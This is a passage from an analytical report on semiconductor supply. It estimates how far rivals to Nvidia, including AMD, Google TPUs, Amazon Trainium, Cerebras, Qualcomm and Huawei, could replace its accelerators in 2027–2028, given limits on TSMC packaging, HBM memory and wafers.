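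Su was less direct about shortages. Asked whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components, she said AMD was working with its suppliers on wafers, substrates, packaging and memory and saw a good opportunity to increase supply. The claim that demand exceeds supply comes from 东方财富网's summary of the call, and Su may not have put it that way. But AMD raised its 2027 forecast after getting more supply, so limited supply had probably been holding it back.

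Smaller buyers will find it easier to order AMD's Helios systems. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are due to start shipping them in the fourth quarter of 2026, so a neocloud will be able to buy from its usual server maker. Software may also be less of an obstacle than it was. AMD told investors that one Anthropic engineer, using Claude, got Anthropic's latest model running on a rack of MI355X accelerators in a weekend, though few neoclouds have engineers like Anthropic's. Neither easier ordering nor easier software setup increases the number of accelerators AMD can make.

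#### Could AMD make fewer processors instead?

AMD's one source of extra packaging that does not depend on Nvidia or TSMC's new lines is the share it uses for Venice, some of which it could give to accelerators. The analyst forecasts 6.75 million Venice processors from 270,000 wafers. If AMD moved a tenth of those wafers to accelerators, it would give up 675,000 Venice processors and could package about 216,000 more MI455Xs. Venice and the MI455X's computing dies both use TSMC's 2-nanometre process, so AMD might be able to move some 2-nanometre wafers as well.

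The extra accelerators would still need 93 million gigabytes of HBM, none of which would come from Venice because it does not use HBM. They would also need more 3-nanometre silicon for their other dies, and TSMC might have to adapt the packaging line. AMD has little reason to try this while it expects server-processor sales to double. But if AMD found the memory, it could make more accelerators sooner this way than by waiting for TSMC to expand.

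### Google

Google makes more accelerators than AMD. Epoch AI estimated that Google produced about 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expected a very large increase during the year to meet demand from Google itself and from customers such as Anthropic. *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports a forecast that would make Google by far the largest alternative to Nvidia by number of chips.

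Google would have trouble getting enough memory and packaging for 8.8 million TPUs. With 192 gigabytes each, as in a TPU v7, they would need about 1.7 billion gigabytes of HBM, nearly 40% of industry demand in 2026. Some newer TPUs use taller memory stacks and would need more. If 15 TPUs fit on a CoWoS wafer, Google would also need nearly 590,000 wafers, or about 30% of TSMC's likely packaging output in 2027. Intel may package some of the TPUs, but the memory would still have to come from the same three makers. The forecast is better read as an estimate of what Google might sell if its suppliers could supply enough parts.

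Google decides how its TPUs should work, and Broadcom or MediaTek helps turn that into a layout and arranges production at TSMC. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 2.5 million TPUs from MediaTek in 2027 would be 28% of the forecast 8.8 million, if the two forecasts count the same things. A second partner doesn't increase the total supply of wafers, but MediaTek also buys 3-nanometre wafers for phone processors and may be able to use some of them for TPUs if phone sales fall.

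#### Did packaging cut the 2026 target?

Google is often said to have planned 4 million TPUs for 2026 and cut that to 3 million because it could not get enough CoWoS capacity. The claim appears in an investor feed's summary, *Google Slashes 2026 TPU Target 25% Due to Taiwan Semiconductor CoWoS Bottleneck*, which probably dates from early January, since it mentions a trading signal from 2 January. The summary cites unnamed "industry reports", and Google has not confirmed either number.

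The lower figure is plausible. If Duprey's forecast of a tripling starts from 2026, it implies about 2.9 million TPUs that year. To reach 3 million, Google would have to average about 850,000 in each of the last three quarters, nearly double Epoch AI's estimate for the first. That is demanding but consistent with the increase that Chiam and colleagues described.

None of this shows that Google ever planned 4 million, or that packaging caused a cut. A packaging shortage would fit TSMC's account of the year. But in March, about two months after the feed's summary, Chiam and colleagues described larger TPU production plans and thought wafers had become the tighter limit. Google may have cut its target in the winter and raised it again by spring.

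If the claim is true, Google fell a million TPUs short for lack of a fairly small amount of packaging. A million TPUs need about 70,000 CoWoS wafers, roughly 5% of what TSMC's customers wanted in 2026. Suppliers expect TSMC to end the year with capacity for 20,000 more wafers a month than it first planned. If Google got all of that extra capacity, it would cover the missing million in three and a half months, but every other customer wants those wafers too.

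#### From renting TPUs to selling them

Until recently, outside companies could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. In July, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reported that this was starting to change. By October, Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers and was supplying complete TPU systems for customers' own data centres, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026).

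Google is also using other companies to reach buyers. Oracle will offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, but EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed how many. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, has signed a $16.8 billion contract with Google. So a neocloud that wants to own its hardware can now consider Google as well as AMD.

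A new customer for Google's TPUs would have to wait. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told investors in October that Google had signed contracts for all its TPU inventory, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Google expects sales of TPU systems to rise markedly in 2027. Morgan Stanley forecasts direct TPU sales of $84 billion that year and $108 billion in 2028, according to 정's *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 per TPU, including the rest of the system, $84 billion would buy about 3.4 million TPUs.

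Anthropic is one of the main buyers. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. In April 2026 it agreed with Google and Broadcom on several more gigawatts, starting in 2027.

At the end of September, Google Cloud had $561 billion of signed business still to deliver. It expects to record slightly more than 55% of that, or about $309 billion, as revenue within 24 months. At its third-quarter rate of $30.7 billion, it would take in only $246 billion in that time. Its quarterly revenue must therefore average about 25% more than in the third quarter just to deliver existing contracts on schedule. Those contracts cover storage, software and rented Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs, so the total reflects demand for Google Cloud overall and is a poor guide to how many TPUs Google has promised.

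Kurian said in September that five-year commitments made up most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). A TPU that Google installs in 2027 for a customer with one of these commitments may not be available to anyone else until 2032.

Google needs more computing for itself, too. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that use of its new Gemini 4 Argon model had grown quickly despite a shortage of computing. Google plans to use more of other companies' computing capacity in the fourth quarter, so it is unlikely to have many idle TPUs.

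It is unclear how much supply Google has secured for 2027. Rijo reports that its parent, Alphabet, had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. That is more than three times Nvidia's supply commitments in July, but it covers much more than chip components, including electricity and video rights. Google can evidently pay for any memory it can find, but most 2027 HBM is already under contract, so its money will help more in 2028.

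### Amazon

Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, designs Trainium with outside help. According to trade reports, Marvell was a main partner on Trainium2, and Alchip, a Taiwanese chip-design company, was a main partner on Trainium3. These partners do much of the detailed layout and deal with the factory, as Broadcom does for Google.

Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to start making Trainium3 wafers in early 2026 and to increase output greatly in the second half of the year. Amazon has not published how many Trainium3s it makes or plans to make in 2027.

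Google's Kurian said that its accelerator business was more than twice the size of the next hyperscaler's, probably Amazon's. He did not explain how he measured this, and he was praising his own product. If he meant revenue, the gap in the number of chips could be smaller, because a Trainium3 is smaller, has less memory and probably costs less than a TPU v7.

Chen links the extra 3-nanometre capacity that Amazon reportedly obtained in September to an increase in its tape-outs, the finished chip layouts it sends to the factory. Some of the capacity may therefore be for new chips that still need testing. If TSMC finished the first extra wafers for an existing design in mid-September, the accelerators would ship in early January 2027. Nobody has reported how many wafers are involved, or whether Amazon also obtained the packaging and HBM for them.

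Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in his April 2026 letter to shareholders that the company's Trainium3 chip was nearly fully subscribed and that customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4. He wrote that Trainium4 was still about 18 months from wide availability, which would put it in late 2027, too late to help much in the first year after buyers left Nvidia.

Two AI developers account for much of the demand. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and in April Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. Both agreements run for years, and Amazon has not said how much capacity it will deliver under either in 2027.

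Trainium also suits only some of the buyers who might leave Nvidia. A bank or a start-up can rent it by the hour from Amazon, but a neocloud can't easily build a business on it, because Amazon keeps the chips in its own cloud and would be a direct competitor. In his letter, Jassy raised the possibility of selling racks to others in future, as Google now does. Amazon is still buying Nvidia GPUs by the million, so it probably doesn't have many Trainiums to spare.

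### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft introduced the Maia 200, which TSMC makes on its 3-nanometre process, in January 2026. Microsoft uses the chip in its own data centres to run AI models, including some it offers to customers. Those customers may therefore use a Maia without knowing it, but a neocloud cannot buy one.

Meta designs its MTIA accelerators for its own services. Chiam and colleagues expected Meta to move to 3-nanometre silicon like the others, but in much lower volumes. Meta's 6-gigawatt deal with AMD suggests it does not expect MTIA to meet most of its needs soon.

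OpenAI is developing an accelerator with Broadcom. In October 2025 the two companies announced plans for 10 gigawatts of systems, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. Kovar reports that OpenAI has chosen an AMD server processor to run alongside the accelerators in its first systems, so the project is past the planning stage.

Outside buyers would gain only indirectly from these three programmes. If OpenAI's own accelerator worked well, OpenAI might order fewer from AMD, and AMD could sell the ones OpenAI no longer needed to a neocloud. But OpenAI's chip would use wafers, packaging and memory that might otherwise have gone to AMD. While those inputs are scarce, the total number of accelerators would barely change.

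### How long does a new custom chip take?

A large buyer that disliked Nvidia's terms could commission its own accelerator, but OpenAI's project with Broadcom suggests this would take more than two years. The companies had been working on the design for about 18 months when they announced it in October 2025, so they began around April 2024. If the first systems arrive in the second half of 2026 as planned, the work will have taken 27 to 32 months, and volume production will come later.

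For a company without an earlier design to build on, a rough schedule might look like this:

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Decide what the chip should do, then design and check its logic | 12–18 months |
| Lay out the circuits and the package, up to tape-out | 4–8 months, partly overlapping |
| Make the first samples | about 6 months |
| Test them and correct faults | 3–10 months |
| Make the first volume chips | about 4 months |

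The total is two to three and a half years. A company that began in December 2026 would receive its first volume chips between December 2028 and mid-2030.

The testing stage is the hardest to predict. Engineers can use software to work around some faults, but others require a change to the chip's layout. The factory then has to make new samples, which can add half a year. Even experienced companies fall behind schedule. The Information reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had delayed mass production of its next Maia chip from 2025 to 2026.

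Google developed its first TPU much faster, and was using it in its data centres in 2015, 15 months after the project started. But that chip used an older, simpler manufacturing process and ordinary memory, so it needed no CoWoS or HBM. It also only had to run finished AI models, whereas most of today's accelerators must train them too.

Google now releases new TPUs much more often. In November its infrastructure chief announced the 8tx and the 8i Max, bringing the year's total to four new TPU systems (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google can do this because several teams work at once and reuse parts of earlier designs. A newcomer couldn't match that pace by hiring Broadcom, although Broadcom's ready-made circuits would save it some work.

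A new designer would also have to reserve wafers, packaging and memory long before it knew whether its chip worked. TSMC and the memory makers might prefer a customer with a product already on sale. Buyers who want to leave Nvidia in 2027 can therefore realistically choose only accelerators that already exist or are close to production.

### What is left to buy

The same few companies have reserved much of the output of all three of Nvidia's main rivals. Anthropic uses accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon, and OpenAI has its own chip and large agreements with AMD and Amazon. A foreign neocloud would be bidding against these companies for chips from any of the three rivals.

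Some reserved chips could still become available. AI developers are paying for these deals partly with borrowed money, and a developer that could not raise enough, or whose data centre was late, might have to postpone deliveries. AMD could then sell the accelerators to another customer within weeks, because they would already be built. Postponing a tenth of AMD's planned 2027 deployments would free 100,000 to 150,000 accelerators. Google could also sell postponed TPU systems to other customers, although it might prefer to keep them for its own models.

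The table gives the most that public information supports. "Unknown" means the designer may have some chips left but has not said how many.

| Designer | Recent output | Plan or forecast for 2027 | Who can get the chips | Uncommitted output for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | at most about 170,000 in Q3 2026 (rough estimate) | about 3 gigawatts, or 1–1.5 million (rough estimate) | any buyer, directly or through server makers | unknown, probably small |
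| Google | about 441,000 in Q1 2026 (Epoch AI) | up to 8.8 million (forecast reported by Duprey) | cloud customers, and some buyers of whole systems | none in current inventory; unknown for later output |
| Amazon | unknown | unknown | customers of Amazon's cloud | little Trainium3 as of April 2026; unknown for Trainium4 |
| Microsoft | unknown | unknown | Microsoft, and indirectly users of its services | none for sale |
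| Meta | unknown, but low | unknown | Meta | none for sale |
| OpenAI | unknown | part of a 10-gigawatt plan running to 2029 | OpenAI | none for sale |

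## Which accelerators avoid TSMC's packaging or high-bandwidth memory?

If AMD, Google and Amazon have already promised their 2027 output, a buyer could look for an accelerator that needs fewer of the scarce inputs. Several exist, but most avoid only one or two of those inputs.

| Accelerator | Needs TSMC packaging? | Needs HBM? | Needs TSMC wafers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU packaged by Intel | No | Yes | Yes |
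| Accelerators packaged by ASE/SPIL or Amkor | No, or only in part | Yes | Usually |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | No | No | Yes |
| Qualcomm AI200 | No | No | Probably |
| Groq LPU | No | No | No |
| Huawei Ascend | No | Yes, from Chinese makers or old stock | No, apart from old stock |

### Intel's silicon bridges

Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) process joins dies with small silicon bridges set into the substrate only under the edges where two dies meet, whereas CoWoS puts an interposer under all the dies in a package. In EMIB, fast signals between the logic die and its HBM cross a bridge, and other connections run down into the substrate. A package 80 millimetres wide has 12 bridges and one 120 millimetres wide has 20, according to Kwon (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*.

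Small bridges waste less of a round wafer than large interposers do, so EMIB should be cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* cites a Bernstein estimate that EMIB costs a few hundred dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a processor like Nvidia's Rubin. Bernstein warned that Intel has no track record with outside customers against which to check the estimate.

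The original EMIB had trouble supplying power to fast memory because current had to flow around the bridges. A newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical connections that carry power up through each bridge. Intel claims this reduces voltage loss by 68% to 80%, according to Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*. They consider EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, though still behind in some features, such as built-in voltage regulators.

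On 4 December 2026 Intel said it had begun making the first batches of a 120-millimetre EMIB-T package for a customer it did not name, and would increase production in 2027. Intel has validated HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for packages of this size, but a designer would still have to test the memory in its own product (GeekRadar, *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers*, 2026).

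#### Who is using EMIB?

The customer may well be Google, which plans to use EMIB-T for a TPU code-named Humufish, due in the second half of 2027. In June, The Information reported that Google had ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* says that TSMC will make the main logic die and Intel will package it, though some reports took the order to mean that Intel would make the whole chip. Wccftech's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”* reports that Humufish will use HBM4.

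Amazon's plans are less clear. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that Trainium and the TPU were both adopting EMIB "to different degrees", but TrendForce reported in April that Amazon was still in discussions. Microsoft agreed in November to use EMIB for future chips in its Azure cloud, though the agreement doesn't specify which ones. Microsoft was the first company to commit to EMIB publicly, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026).

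Nvidia may also use Intel's packaging lines, so its rivals can't count on having them to themselves. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Intel will package about a quarter of Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, due in 2028.

#### What could hold EMIB back?

In May 2026, Intel's EMIB-T packaging had a yield of about 90% in validation tests, according to the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. Intel's benchmark is ordinary chip packaging, which has yields above 98%. *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* argues that raising the yield from 90% to 98% is harder than reaching 90%. That increase matters a great deal when memory is scarce. If Intel started a million packages with eight HBM stacks each, a 90% yield would ruin 800,000 stacks, while a 98% yield would ruin 160,000. Intel said in December that its substrate yield was ahead of its year-end target, but it gave no figure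 for finished packages.

Large packages also bend as they heat and cool, which can pull tiny contacts out of line. Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a 240-millimetre sample that Intel exhibited, though the sample has four times the area of the package now in production.

Google also needs wafers from TSMC, which would lose the packaging business to Intel. Wei says he welcomes Intel's packaging because it lets TSMC sell more wafers. But Kuo wrote in May that TSMC had not decided how many advanced wafers to give Humufish, partly because it still wanted the packaging orders. TSMC's other, more defensible reason was to avoid making scarce logic dies that Intel might be unable to package. Kuo adds that substrate supply will also limit output. Intel's managers, Tan and Zinsner (2026), told investors in July in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* that shortages of wafers, memory and substrates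 would persist for the foreseeable future.

#### How many accelerators could Intel package?

An order for 3 million TPUs in 2028 averages 250,000 a month. If Intel started volume production in July 2027 and climbed steadily to that rate by January 2028, it would package about 750,000 TPUs in 2027, but only the roughly 330,000 finished by the end of October would ship that year. This assumes nothing goes wrong, so the real number is likely to be lower.

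An estimate of 3 million to 5 million packages seems reasonable for 2028. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* forecasts nearly 5 million for Humufish and a sister TPU combined, if EMIB-T's yield and TSMC's CoWoS allocation allow it. Intel's finance chief has spoken of packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year. SemiWiki cites a Bernstein estimate that a million EMIB-T chips would bring Intel close to $1 billion, so deals of that size would mean several million chips a year.

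Most of these packages would hold Google's TPUs, which a neocloud could buy only if Google chose to sell them. Other designers would benefit indirectly. If 15 TPUs fit on a CoWoS wafer, moving 3 million of them to Intel would free about 200,000 wafers a year at TSMC, or more if the TPUs are so large that fewer fit. But Google's own growth might use up the freed capacity. The brokerage Fubon estimates that Google plans 12 million to 15 million TPUs in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware, so Intel would package only a fifth to a quarter of them.

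### ASE/SPIL and Amkor

The largest outside packagers are ASE, a Taiwanese company that owns SPIL, and Amkor, an American company with large plants in Asia. Industry estimates put their combined planned capacity for CoWoS-type packaging at about 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, or 40% of TSMC's reported target for the same date.

The two capacities may overlap. TSMC has long used outside packagers for some of the last stage of CoWoS, mounting the finished pieces on substrates. If the 80,000 includes wafers that TSMC has already processed, adding it to TSMC's capacity counts them twice. Only lines that can do the whole process let a designer avoid TSMC's packaging altogether.

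Even if complete lines made up all 80,000 wafers of monthly capacity, existing customers could use nearly all the extra capacity in 2027. If the outside packagers start the year at 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a month and expand steadily to 80,000, they would package 600,000 to 720,000 wafers that year, including 240,000 to 360,000 on new lines. Morgan Stanley's demand forecast exceeds TSMC's likely output by nearly 700,000 wafers. The outside packagers might close that gap, but they would have little capacity left for buyers who had just decided to leave Nvidia.

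Outside packagers could package 960,000 wafers in 2028 if they ran 80,000 a month all year. At eight MI455Xs per wafer, that is enough for 7.7 million of AMD's newest accelerators. But those accelerators would need 3.3 billion gigabytes of HBM, more than three-quarters of the whole industry's 2026 demand, and roughly 50,000 advanced logic wafers a month. Outside packagers can therefore remove the packaging limit for a rival to Nvidia by 2028, but limited supplies of memory and logic wafers would leave much of that capacity unused.

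Nvidia also uses packagers other than TSMC, as it did for its H200s. A company that moves its chips to one of them must design and test a new package, so a rival that has not started is unlikely to gain much in 2027. Amkor's new plant in Arizona will not start production until 2028.

### Keeping the model on the chip

Some designers avoid HBM by storing data in SRAM, memory built from transistors on the logic die. Their chips have no memory stacks to connect, so they don't need CoWoS either.

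SRAM is attractive because running a language model is often limited by how fast the chip can read memory. The model produces text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training. For a single user,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights read

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and a chip must read all of them to produce each token for a user. Nvidia's B200 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second from its HBM, so it can produce at most about 114 tokens a second for one user. Its total output is much higher because it can serve many users with each reading of the weights. SRAM can be thousands of times faster than HBM, so chips that store the weights in it can answer each user much sooner.

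SRAM's disadvantage is that it takes up far more room per bit than high-bandwidth memory. Cerebras, an American company, deals with this by using a whole wafer as one chip. TSMC makes the Cerebras WSE-3 on a 5-nanometre process, with wires crossing the lines where a saw would normally separate the dies. The chip is about 21 centimetres on each side but holds only 44 gigabytes of memory. Storing a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take 23 of these wafers or three of AMD's MI455Xs.

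Groq's LPU is an ordinary-sized chip. The first generation held 0.23 gigabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model needs about 300 of them. In 2024 Groq planned to deploy 108,000 LPUs by March 2025, enough to hold only about 350 copies of that model.

#### Training or only running models

Training takes more memory than running a finished model, because the chip also has to store information about how to adjust each weight. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for the 70-billion-weight model, before counting intermediate results. Groq designed its chips only to run models. Cerebras' systems can also train them by keeping the weights in a separate memory unit and sending them to the wafer one layer at a time. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has trained Arabic-language models this way. But most of the recent demand for Cerebras' systems is for running models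 quickly, and the largest AI developers still train on accelerators with HBM.

#### How much could Cerebras and Groq supply?

Cerebras is growing from a small base. Its revenue in 2025 was about $510 million. If all of that came from selling systems at an assumed $2 million each, it would have sold about 250. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity by the end of 2028, in a deal worth more than $10 billion.

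A Cerebras system draws about 23 kilowatts, or perhaps 30 with cooling and other equipment, so 750 megawatts would power about 25,000 systems, each using one wafer. TSMC makes several times that many 3-nanometre wafers every month, and Cerebras uses the less crowded 5-nanometre process, so wafer supply is unlikely to limit Cerebras. Its harder task is to increase production from hundreds of systems a year to thousands, each with unusual power and cooling equipment.

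If Cerebras delivered OpenAI's order evenly over three years, it would install about 250 megawatts in 2027, nearly all of it for OpenAI. That is a twelfth of what AMD's customers plan to install. By the end of 2028, Cerebras might install as much for other customers as for OpenAI, about 1.5 gigawatts in total, but it would have to expand production much faster than OpenAI's contract requires.

Groq once offered the most complete way to avoid both limits. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, made Groq's first chips on an old 14-nanometre process, and they needed nothing from TSMC or the HBM makers. In February 2025 Saudi Arabia committed $1.5 billion to buying more of Groq's computing capacity. But in December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion and hired its founder. Samsung now makes the newest version of Groq's chip, the LPU, for Nvidia, which sells it in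 racks alongside its GPUs. Ordering one would therefore not help a neocloud avoid Nvidia's terms. Groq still runs a cloud service with its older chips, but it is unlikely to add much supply of its own by 2028.

Amazon entered this market in December 2026 with Trainium3SR, which Schilling's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* calls an SRAM chip. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as Amazon's move into low-latency computing, which aims to answer each user quickly. If the chip doesn't use HBM, Amazon could increase production without bidding for more memory stacks. It would probably still need TSMC wafers, and customers would want it for running models rather than training them.

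### Ordinary memory

A designer can also use LPDDR, the cheaper, low-power memory found in phones and PCs. Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, announced the AI200 in October 2025 for sale in 2026. Each card has 768 gigabytes of LPDDR. Intel has announced a similar product, Crescent Island, with 160 gigabytes. Both companies designed these accelerators to run trained models.

Accelerators with ordinary memory can hold large models but read them more slowly than accelerators with HBM. A typical data-centre card of this kind reads 900 gigabytes a second. At that speed, it could produce at most about 13 tokens a second for one user of a 70-gigabyte model. That is enough for summarizing documents overnight, but a programmer waiting for an AI agent would find it slow. Designers can split a model across several cards to speed it up, but this costs more.

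The shortage also affects accelerators that use ordinary memory, because the same companies make it and HBM, and they have reportedly committed all their 2027 output of both. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the 768 gigabytes in Qualcomm's AI200 take as much capacity as 190 to 260 gigabytes of HBM, slightly less than an Nvidia B300 needs. Qualcomm avoids the difficult stacking and qualification of HBM, but it still has to outbid phone and server makers for DRAM.

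Qualcomm's first large customer, the Saudi AI company Humain, plans to install 200 megawatts of Qualcomm accelerators, starting in 2026. A rack of Qualcomm's AI200 accelerators draws 160 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts is at most 1,250 racks. All makers of such accelerators together might deliver another few hundred megawatts in 2027. Even if Qualcomm delivered five contracts of Humain's size by the end of 2028, they would total 1 gigawatt, a third of what AMD's customers plan to install in 2027 alone.

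### China's separate supply chain

Chinese buyers have already had to look for substitutes because the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best accelerators to China since October 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. It has also restricted the supply of HBM and chipmaking machines to China, and it stops Huawei from using TSMC, so Chinese companies have had to develop replacements for all three shared inputs.

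Chinese designers had made considerable progress by 2025. The research firm IDC estimated that buyers in China received about 4 million accelerators that year. Chinese designers supplied about 1.65 million, or 41%, and roughly half of those were Huawei's Ascends. Alibaba's chip unit supplied about 265,000, and Baidu's chip unit and Cambricon supplied about 116,000 each. But more than three years after the first restrictions, Nvidia still supplied about 2.2 million, mostly weaker models that it could legally sell in China.

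Huawei planned to grow quickly in 2026. Bloomberg reported that it aimed to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, compared with up to 1 million in 2025. The company reportedly expected its AI chip revenue to grow by 60% as well, from about $7.5 billion to $12 billion. It hoped to ship about 750,000 units of its main new product, the Ascend 950PR, during the year. These are targets, and there is no complete count of 2026 shipments yet.

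#### How far did memory limit Huawei?

Huawei's earlier growth relied heavily on stockpiled foreign parts. It obtained more than 2 million logic dies from TSMC through an intermediary, and Chinese companies bought large quantities of Samsung's HBM before the United States banned such sales in December 2024. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could make more logic dies, but no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

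In September 2025 SemiAnalysis concluded that HBM had become Huawei's main limit. It expected the stock of foreign HBM to run out around the end of that year and estimated that CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, could produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so 2 million would be enough for only 250,000 chips. That estimate of CXMT's output may have been too high, since Counterpoint recorded no HBM sales for the company in the second quarter of 2026.

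Huawei responded by developing its own HBM. The first version, in the 950PR, provides 128 gigabytes and reads 1,600 gigabytes a second, half the rate of the foreign memory in the older 910C and a fifth of the rate of the memory in Nvidia's B200. Huawei recommends the 950PR for tasks that depend less on memory speed, such as processing a user's question before the model starts to answer. It planned a faster version, the 950DT, for the end of 2026. Domestic memory thus appears to have limited the quality of Huawei's accelerators as well as their number.

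#### What does this suggest about buyers elsewhere?

China's experience shows that buyers who lose access to Nvidia can support a large domestic industry within three or four years, even with inferior factories. It also shows that logic dies and packaging are not enough without memory. A neocloud in Malaysia has a much easier task in some respects, because it can buy from AMD or Google, which can use TSMC and all three HBM makers.

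But the neocloud would not have the Chinese government's support. China has subsidized its chipmakers and pressed companies to buy from them, so Huawei could expand with little fear of losing customers if Nvidia returned. A rival outside China would not have that assurance. Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia GPUs in other countries, and some used smuggled ones, so China's experience doesn't show how they would have managed with domestic chips alone.

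In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, so the neocloud would take a legal risk by buying them. Huawei also has plenty of demand in China. If its shipments grew by 60% a year from IDC's figure of about 812,000 in 2025, and it could get enough memory, it would ship 2.1 million accelerators in 2027 and 3.3 million in 2028. If it exported 5% of them, buyers outside China would get about 100,000 in 2027 and 170,000 in 2028, each much less powerful than the Nvidia GPU it replaced.

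## How much substitution is possible within a year, and over several years?

If the buyers of a fifth of Nvidia's chips decided to switch, rivals could supply them by using capacity that Nvidia gives up or by adding capacity beyond their existing plans. The chips that AMD and Google already plan to make would help little, because other customers have claimed most of them.

### A simple model

Rivals' extra output is the smallest amount that logic wafers, packaging and memory each allow. For packaging, the share of departing buyers that rivals can serve is

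share served = (rD + G) / D, up to 100%

where D is the number of CoWoS wafers that the departing buyers' Nvidia chips would have used, r is the fraction of those wafers that Nvidia gives up and rivals turn into accelerators in time, and G is the packaging that rivals obtain beyond their existing plans. Both r and G are assumptions, since no company publishes anything from which to calculate them.

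Morgan Stanley's mid-2026 forecast, which 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* reports, gives Nvidia 780,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and everyone else 604,000. A fifth of Nvidia's wafers is 156,000. To replace them all, the other customers would need 26% more packaging than they have. If G is 30,000 wafers, the results are:

| Share of Nvidia's buyers who leave | D, in wafers | Served if r = 0 | Served if r = ½ | Served if r = 1 |
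|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 78,000 | 38% | 88% | all |
| A fifth | 156,000 | 19% | 69% | all |
| Half | 390,000 | 8% | 58% | all |

The formula equals r + G/D, so new capacity helps a small group of departing buyers much more than a large one. Each increase of 0.1 in r adds ten percentage points to the result, whatever the size of the group.

The figure of 30,000 is a guess, but TSMC's past expansion gives it some support. In November 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 from 100,000 wafers a month to at least 120,000 to 130,000, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025). Suppose TSMC responded to customers leaving Nvidia by adding 25,000 wafers a month to its planned capacity within a year. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, as Chen reported in July, so the new lines might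 start in the eighth month and increase output steadily until the twelfth. They would package 75,000 wafers. If rivals got 44% of these, the same share as in 2026, they would have 33,000, though more than half would ship after the year ended.

TSMC may be able to add much less packaging capacity at shorter notice. *Foundry 2.0*, a March report from the research firm IDC (Zeng, 2026), put TSMC's CoWoS target at 125,000 wafers a month. Suppliers now expect slightly more than 130,000 at the end of the year, so TSMC has added only about 5,000 a month to that target since the spring.

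Packaging outside TSMC adds little to G because rivals' plans already include it. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8% of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, leaving about 3.7 million for other packagers. Server processors also take up capacity at those packagers. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that processor orders are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor because TSMC's lines are full and it gives accelerators priority.

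### Repeating the sum for memory and wafers

Morgan Stanley's analysts have also estimated how much HBM each accelerator model will use in 2026. *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026), published in May, includes an estimate of 875,000 wafers for Nvidia's share of packaging, which is larger than the bank's later estimate. But the May figure includes 90,000 wafers for Nvidia's Vera processors and 60,000 for a group that includes network chips.

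| 2026 forecast, accelerators only | Nvidia | Rivals | A fifth of Nvidia's, compared with rivals' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 725,000 | 449,000 | 32% |
| HBM, in gigabytes | 2.46 billion | 1.47 billion | 33% |
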